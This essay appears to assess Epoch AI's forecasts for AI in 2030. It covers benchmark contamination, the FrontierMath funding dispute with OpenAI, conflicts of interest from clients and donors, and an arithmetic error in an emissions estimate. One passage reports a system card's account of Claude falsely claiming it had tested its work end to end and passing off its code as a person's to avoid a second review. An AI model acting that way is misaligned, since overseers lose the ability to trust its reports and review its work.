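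OpenAI called the faulty problems, about 82 or 16% of the set, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet a model that scores 95.5% fails only about 23 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 of the faulty ones. Some of these passes may be good guesses, but models have probably also memorised solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", with an estimated error rate of 5-10%.

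Models score lower on newer tests. Mythos 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends because it found much less evidence of memorised answers on that test. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from private businesses, so models are unlikely to have seen it. The best system, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts in September 2026. This figure is rough because the benchmark has only ten tasks, but it suggests that everyday business software is much harder for AI than the older benchmark implies.

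Models may also have solved RE-Bench earlier than Epoch projected. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 62% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But those results are pass-or-fail, while Epoch extrapolated a continuous score. On that scale, 1 matches a strong reference solution and Epoch set 100% at 1.5, so a model could pass nearly every task and still score below 100%. The 2027 date looks cautious, but the two measures are too different to be sure.

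Near-perfect scores have not meant that AI can replace research engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety and capability report on Mythos 5, rates the model "well below" Anthropic's human engineers at AI research and development. In one incident, Claude reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough. In others, it falsely said it had tested its work end to end, and it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. These failures support Epoch's worry that supervision would remain a bottleneck.

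It is too early to judge Epoch's predictions for biology and weather, which are for 2030. Checking its ProtocolQA curve directly may also get harder, because developers are moving on to other tests. Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos 5 include protocol troubleshooting and LABBench2, a successor to the collection that contains ProtocolQA. Biologists may also be unable to use some of the models' capabilities. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from high-risk tasks in biology and gives only a few trusted partners access to the version without those safeguards. Epoch's list of obstacles to using AI in research covers reliability, workflow, cost and specialist data, but not such restrictions.

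### Whether adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

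Epoch agrees in part, since its drug forecast assumes that clinical trials and regulators will limit how fast drugs arrive, however good the models become. It is more optimistic about desk work, arguing that people have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology, that reliability is improving, and that the price of a given level of ability falls at least tenfold a year. It also calculates that there will be enough chips. If a quarter of the world's work can be done remotely and three billion people each work a third of the time, about 250 million high-end chips could assist all the remote work happening at any moment. Epoch projects the equivalent of 600 million by 2030, at least half of them for inference.

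That calculation answers the worry about supply, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan ask whether organisations can change how they work, a problem that more chips won't fix. The "chasm" they describe is also a problem for Epoch's method, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can score and so favours the kind of task at which AI improves fastest. The results of 2026 fit their view fairly well. AI did best where a computer could check the proof, and Anthropic found that its model was still well short of its own engineers. The results are weaker evidence that adoption will stay slow, because organisations would have to change less to use AI that can check and correct its own work.

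## Whether money from AI companies compromises Epoch's forecasts

A paying client could get Epoch to change its findings, or it could choose which questions Epoch studies. Even if the client did neither, Epoch might hesitate to publish anything that could end the relationship. Each kind of influence would leave different evidence. A changed finding would probably conflict with Epoch's other work, but if the client only chose the questions, every number could still be correct.

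### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's independence first became an issue over money from OpenAI, not Google DeepMind. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark Epoch announced in November 2024, and had most of the solutions. Epoch did not tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

OpenAI's funding of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark became public on 20 December 2024, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch disclosed the funding in a footnote to a new version of its paper, where it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

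More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most had assumed that only Epoch would use them. A developer that owns a benchmark can benefit from it without ever training a model on the problems. It can test many experimental models against them and keep the changes that raise the score, while its competitors must wait for Epoch to test their finished models.

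Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Marcus was criticising OpenAI rather than Epoch. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had downloaded FrontierMath long after it froze o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing the final version of the model. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce collected this and other statements in a timeline of the dispute.

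Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch later explained that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, had asked for it before the November launch, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch itself was responsible for leaving most of them uninformed. In June 2025 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, added that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

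Another weakness of the apology was its reliance on an unfinished holdout set, meaning problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Besiroglu said Epoch could use the set to check OpenAI's scores independently, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

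On 18 April 2025, Epoch published an unwelcome finding about o3, the flagship model of its major client OpenAI. Epoch's figure was about 10%, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated. Epoch suggested innocent reasons for the gap, including that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

OpenAI remained a client. Epoch AI lists two further OpenAI projects for 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a system for checking answers to open mathematical problems. This is good evidence that Epoch can publish bad news about a client without losing it, although one case can't show that Epoch never holds back.

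The dispute also matters for the 2030 report because the report, which Google DeepMind paid for, predicts progress in mathematics using a benchmark that OpenAI owns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems that remained after Epoch's corrections. Epoch AI had put 20 of the original problems in a holdout set. If the revised benchmark kept that set, GPT-6 Astra solved all or all but one of the remaining holdout problems, so OpenAI's access to the other solutions can't explain the result.

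### Epoch's rules on clients

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding before they take part, and to disclose who pays for a benchmark and who can see its data. It also committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. These promises directly address what went wrong, but they would not have changed who owns FrontierMath, including Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned.

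Epoch AI discloses less about its clients than about its donors. It gives the amounts of most large donations but none for commissioned work, and says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that Google DeepMind has hired Epoch repeatedly, but not whether it paid tens of thousands of dollars or millions in total. That total matters most for judging whether Epoch depends on a client.

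Epoch's funding page now lists "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" among the questions it asks before accepting a client. Epoch added this question between June 2025, when the list did not include it, and November 2026, and does not seem to have announced the change. The question may therefore not have existed when Google DeepMind commissioned the 2030 report, which makes it weaker evidence about that commission. It is also something for Epoch to consider when choosing clients, and readers can't check whether a particular contract guarantees editorial independence. In the June 2025 article, Sevilla did commit Epoch to reporting what the data shows "rather than tailoring it to fit a narrative".

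METR, which evaluates AI models, has a stricter policy. It relies on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and it says on its fundraising page that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. But METR still depends on the companies for access to models and free use of them, and they could withdraw both.

Epoch could probably afford to refuse company money too, because its grants are much larger than its likely income from clients. That weakens both the worry that it depends on Google DeepMind and Epoch's own argument that it needs clients to subsidise its public work. The better argument for taking clients is that Epoch learns from them. For example, the "Rosetta Stone" project with Google DeepMind gave Epoch the method behind its public index of AI capabilities.

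An organization can also come to depend on AI companies for access, even if they don't pay it. In June 2025 Epoch AI was considering testing companies' models before release, which would have improved its expertise, but it worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned.

Epoch's investments in semiconductor and AI stocks are another possible conflict. Epoch says they would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most, presumably those in which AI becomes very valuable. It does not say how much it holds or in which companies. The notice on the 2030 report names the client but does not mention the investments, although the report predicts enormous spending on AI chips. Epoch is unlikely to move the share prices of such large companies, and it loses money if its optimism turns out to be wrong. Even so, it could easily have disclosed the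 stocks in the notice.

### Signs of influence in the 2030 report

Almost nobody seems to have criticised Google DeepMind's commissioning of the report. The few objections to the report online are about its economics, such as how long new technology takes to spread. The best evidence on whether the money influenced the forecasts is therefore in the report itself.

The report's focus on science matches Google DeepMind's interests, although Epoch had good reasons of its own for the choice. The company's influence is easier to see in how the report organises the subject. Epoch sorts the opportunities for AI in science into knowledge, data, experiments, models and solutions, and attributes the scheme to "a recent framework", which comes from *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay that Juan Mateos-Garcia of Google DeepMind co-wrote. The bibliography lists the essay's authors, but the main text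 does not mention their connection to Google DeepMind.

Google also features heavily in the appendix on how AI could cut emissions. Epoch describes seven kinds of application that companies already use or are testing. For five of them it relies on Google's research or products:

- cooling data centres
- changing flight paths to avoid condensation trails
- routing traffic
- scheduling wind power
- controlling home heating with Nest thermostats

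Adding up Epoch's highest estimates for all seven gives savings of about 7% of global emissions, with more than half from these five.

The largest single estimate, 1.6%, is for wind power. It is based on a Google DeepMind pilot that raised the economic value of wind energy by 20%. Epoch then assumes that wind farms would produce 20% more electricity, but better scheduling can make electricity more valuable without producing more of it. Epoch calls the assumption aggressive and describes the estimates as upper bounds. It also cites an outside analysis whose figure for several uses of AI in the power sector is three times as high.

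Epoch's search method can explain the many Google examples in the appendix. Epoch found its applications by searching for "AI emissions" plus the name of each sector, and Google publishes a lot about its climate projects. Elsewhere, the report discusses Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and GenCast, which any serious account of AI in biology and weather forecasting would include. The appendix flatters the client, but Epoch might have written much the same appendix if Google DeepMind hadn't commissioned the report.

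The report also doesn't examine most of the dangers of AI. In the conclusion, Epoch writes, "We have not examined the risks that come with transformative technology." It mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous agents and job losses in a single paragraph. The only potential harm it analyses at length is the effect on the climate. It expects AI's share of emissions to be small and thinks AI might prevent more emissions than it causes. An AI company would probably be happy with that selection. Even if every forecast were right, readers would learn very little about whether the world of 2030 would be safe.

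### The emissions calculation

The estimate of AI's emissions contains an arithmetic error. Epoch assumes that AI will use 640 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030 and that each kilowatt-hour will cause 400 grams of CO₂ emissions, about the average for the world's grids. That gives

640 × 10⁹ kWh × 0.4 kg/kWh = 256 × 10⁹ kg,

or 256 million tonnes. The report prints 124 million tonnes, less than half as much. The printed figure fits electricity use of 310 TWh, which is about 1.2% of the world total, the share that Epoch gives in its summary.

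| AI's electricity use in 2030 | Share of world electricity | Emissions at 400 g/kWh | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 TWh, which fits the printed emissions | 1.2% | 124 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| 640 TWh, as printed | 2.4% | 256 million tonnes | 0.7% |
| 1,280 TWh, if use really doubled every year from 2023 | about 5% | 512 million tonnes | 1.3% |

Epoch probably mixed two forecasts. The worked calculation assumes that AI's electricity use doubles every year, but the emissions figure seems to come from a slower forecast elsewhere in the report, in which use grows about 1.6x a year. Growth at roughly that rate would raise use from 10 TWh in 2023 to 310 TWh in 2030.

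The error matters because Epoch AI uses the result to reassure readers. It writes that AI's emissions would be smaller than the 180 million tonnes it estimates for all data centres in 2025, but at 256 million tonnes they would be larger. The lower figure also looks too low compared with outside projections. If AI accounts for about 350 TWh of the growth in data centres' electricity use that the International Energy Agency expects by 2030, that growth alone would cause 140 million tonnes of emissions at the same emissions rate.

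The mistake makes AI look cleaner, which suits a company that runs data centres, but it is not evidence that the company was involved. People make this sort of mistake when they update one part of a long document and forget another. In the same section, Epoch also reports that Google's emissions, before offsets, rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, and attributes much of the increase to AI data centres, which an author trying to please Google might have left out.

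### Comparison with Epoch's other forecasts

The 2030 report is no more optimistic than Epoch's other work, though it should be if Google DeepMind had pushed Epoch to be more optimistic. In 2024, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues studied much the same question for Epoch in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Google DeepMind did not commission. They examined electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays in moving data during training), and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The commissioned report projects runs of 10²⁹ FLOP, half as much. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier one is for what is feasible and the later one is for what the trend predicts.

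Epoch has made much more dramatic claims elsewhere. In 2025 it released GATE, an economic model in which automation could lead to explosive growth, with more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output going back into AI. In Epoch's podcast *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman argue that people should expect "wild" developments by default. The report's forecast of a helpful research assistant by 2030 is modest by comparison, and it greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

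This is strong evidence that the company did not inflate the findings, but weaker evidence that the sponsor had no effect, because a company can choose a forecaster whose views it already likes. Google DeepMind could read the 2024 study before it hired Epoch, and could reasonably expect a new report to reach similar conclusions. A cautious forecast can also suit a sponsor, since a company that wants public support may prefer a forecast of useful assistants to one of mass automation. Google DeepMind could probably have used almost any forecast by Epoch in some way, so we can't learn much from its interests alone.

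Epoch has also been willing since then to revise the optimistic picture. In May 2026, around the time that Google DeepMind hired it again, Epoch published doubts that compute could keep growing as fast as before, although it could easily have kept quiet to please a regular customer.

### Evidence from sponsored research in medicine

Researchers have studied the effects of company funding most thoroughly in medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, analysed 48 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that the company-funded studies were more likely to find that a product worked and to recommend it, and less likely to find harms. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a 2017 update covered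 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials and reached the same or similar results as earlier reviews.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of trials with mixed funding. This difference does not prove that money changed the results, because companies may pay the full cost only when they expect a product to succeed.

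Funding does not have a clear effect in every field. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria, or nutrients that feed them, and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 80% of the company-funded trials had positive conclusions, compared with 64% of those with other declared funding. The second group had only 11 trials, so the review could easily have missed a real difference.

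Evidence from medicine gives good reason to be suspicious of company-funded research in general, but it doesn't show how much to discount Epoch's forecasts, because nobody can compare thousands of similar AI forecasts with and without company money. Forecasters also have more freedom than people running a clinical trial, since they choose which trends to extend and which obstacles to take seriously. But readers can redo much of Epoch's arithmetic, and by 2030 it should be clear whether its main predictions were right.

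### Donors, former staff and shared assumptions

Money can also affect forecasters who are sincere. *AI 2027 response followup*, a forum post about a scenario of very fast AI progress, argues that the scenario's lead author, a former OpenAI employee, can't see past a story in which OpenAI has a strong financial interest. The post doesn't accuse the author of promoting the company on purpose.

The same argument could apply to Epoch, which shares the AI companies' belief that more compute brings better AI. But the argument is nearly impossible to disprove, because anyone who expects fast progress can seem to be under the industry's influence. Even if the argument is right, the belief could still be true, and in 2026 AI advanced faster in mathematics than Epoch had predicted.

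Epoch's main donor may have as much influence as its clients. Coefficient Giving provides most of Epoch's income and also uses its research. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages the funder's work on AI governance, told Epoch that the timing of advanced AI is "a key crux" for the funder's AI grants and that Epoch's reports often supply numbers for the funder's estimates. Both Coefficient Giving and AI companies have reason to value evidence that powerful AI is coming soon, the funder because it worries about the risks of AI and the companies because such evidence helps to attract investment. Money from both could therefore push Epoch in the same direction.

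Epoch has a reputation for fairness. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said in a testimonial for Epoch that it was "highly trusted by all camps" and that people in Washington did not suspect it of motivated reasoning. Epoch chose which testimonials to publish, so this is only weak evidence of what policymakers think.

Former staff have influenced the 2030 report more clearly. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize with Besiroglu, had earlier written for Epoch about the economics of automation. The report uses Barnett's estimate that people could do 34% of US work tasks remotely. Its argument that broad automation matters more than research comes from an article by both men. Mechanize now sells what companies need to automate work, so its founders have a financial interest in that view. Epoch also says it may negotiate deals with staff who want to make money from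 work they did there.

None of this makes Barnett's estimate wrong, and Epoch's alumni do not all agree. Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research studies the dangers of AI, while Mechanize's founders want to speed up automation. But both organisations make sense only if AI becomes very capable. Epoch would have to look beyond its former colleagues, and probably beyond its funders and clients, to find people who would seriously challenge that assumption.
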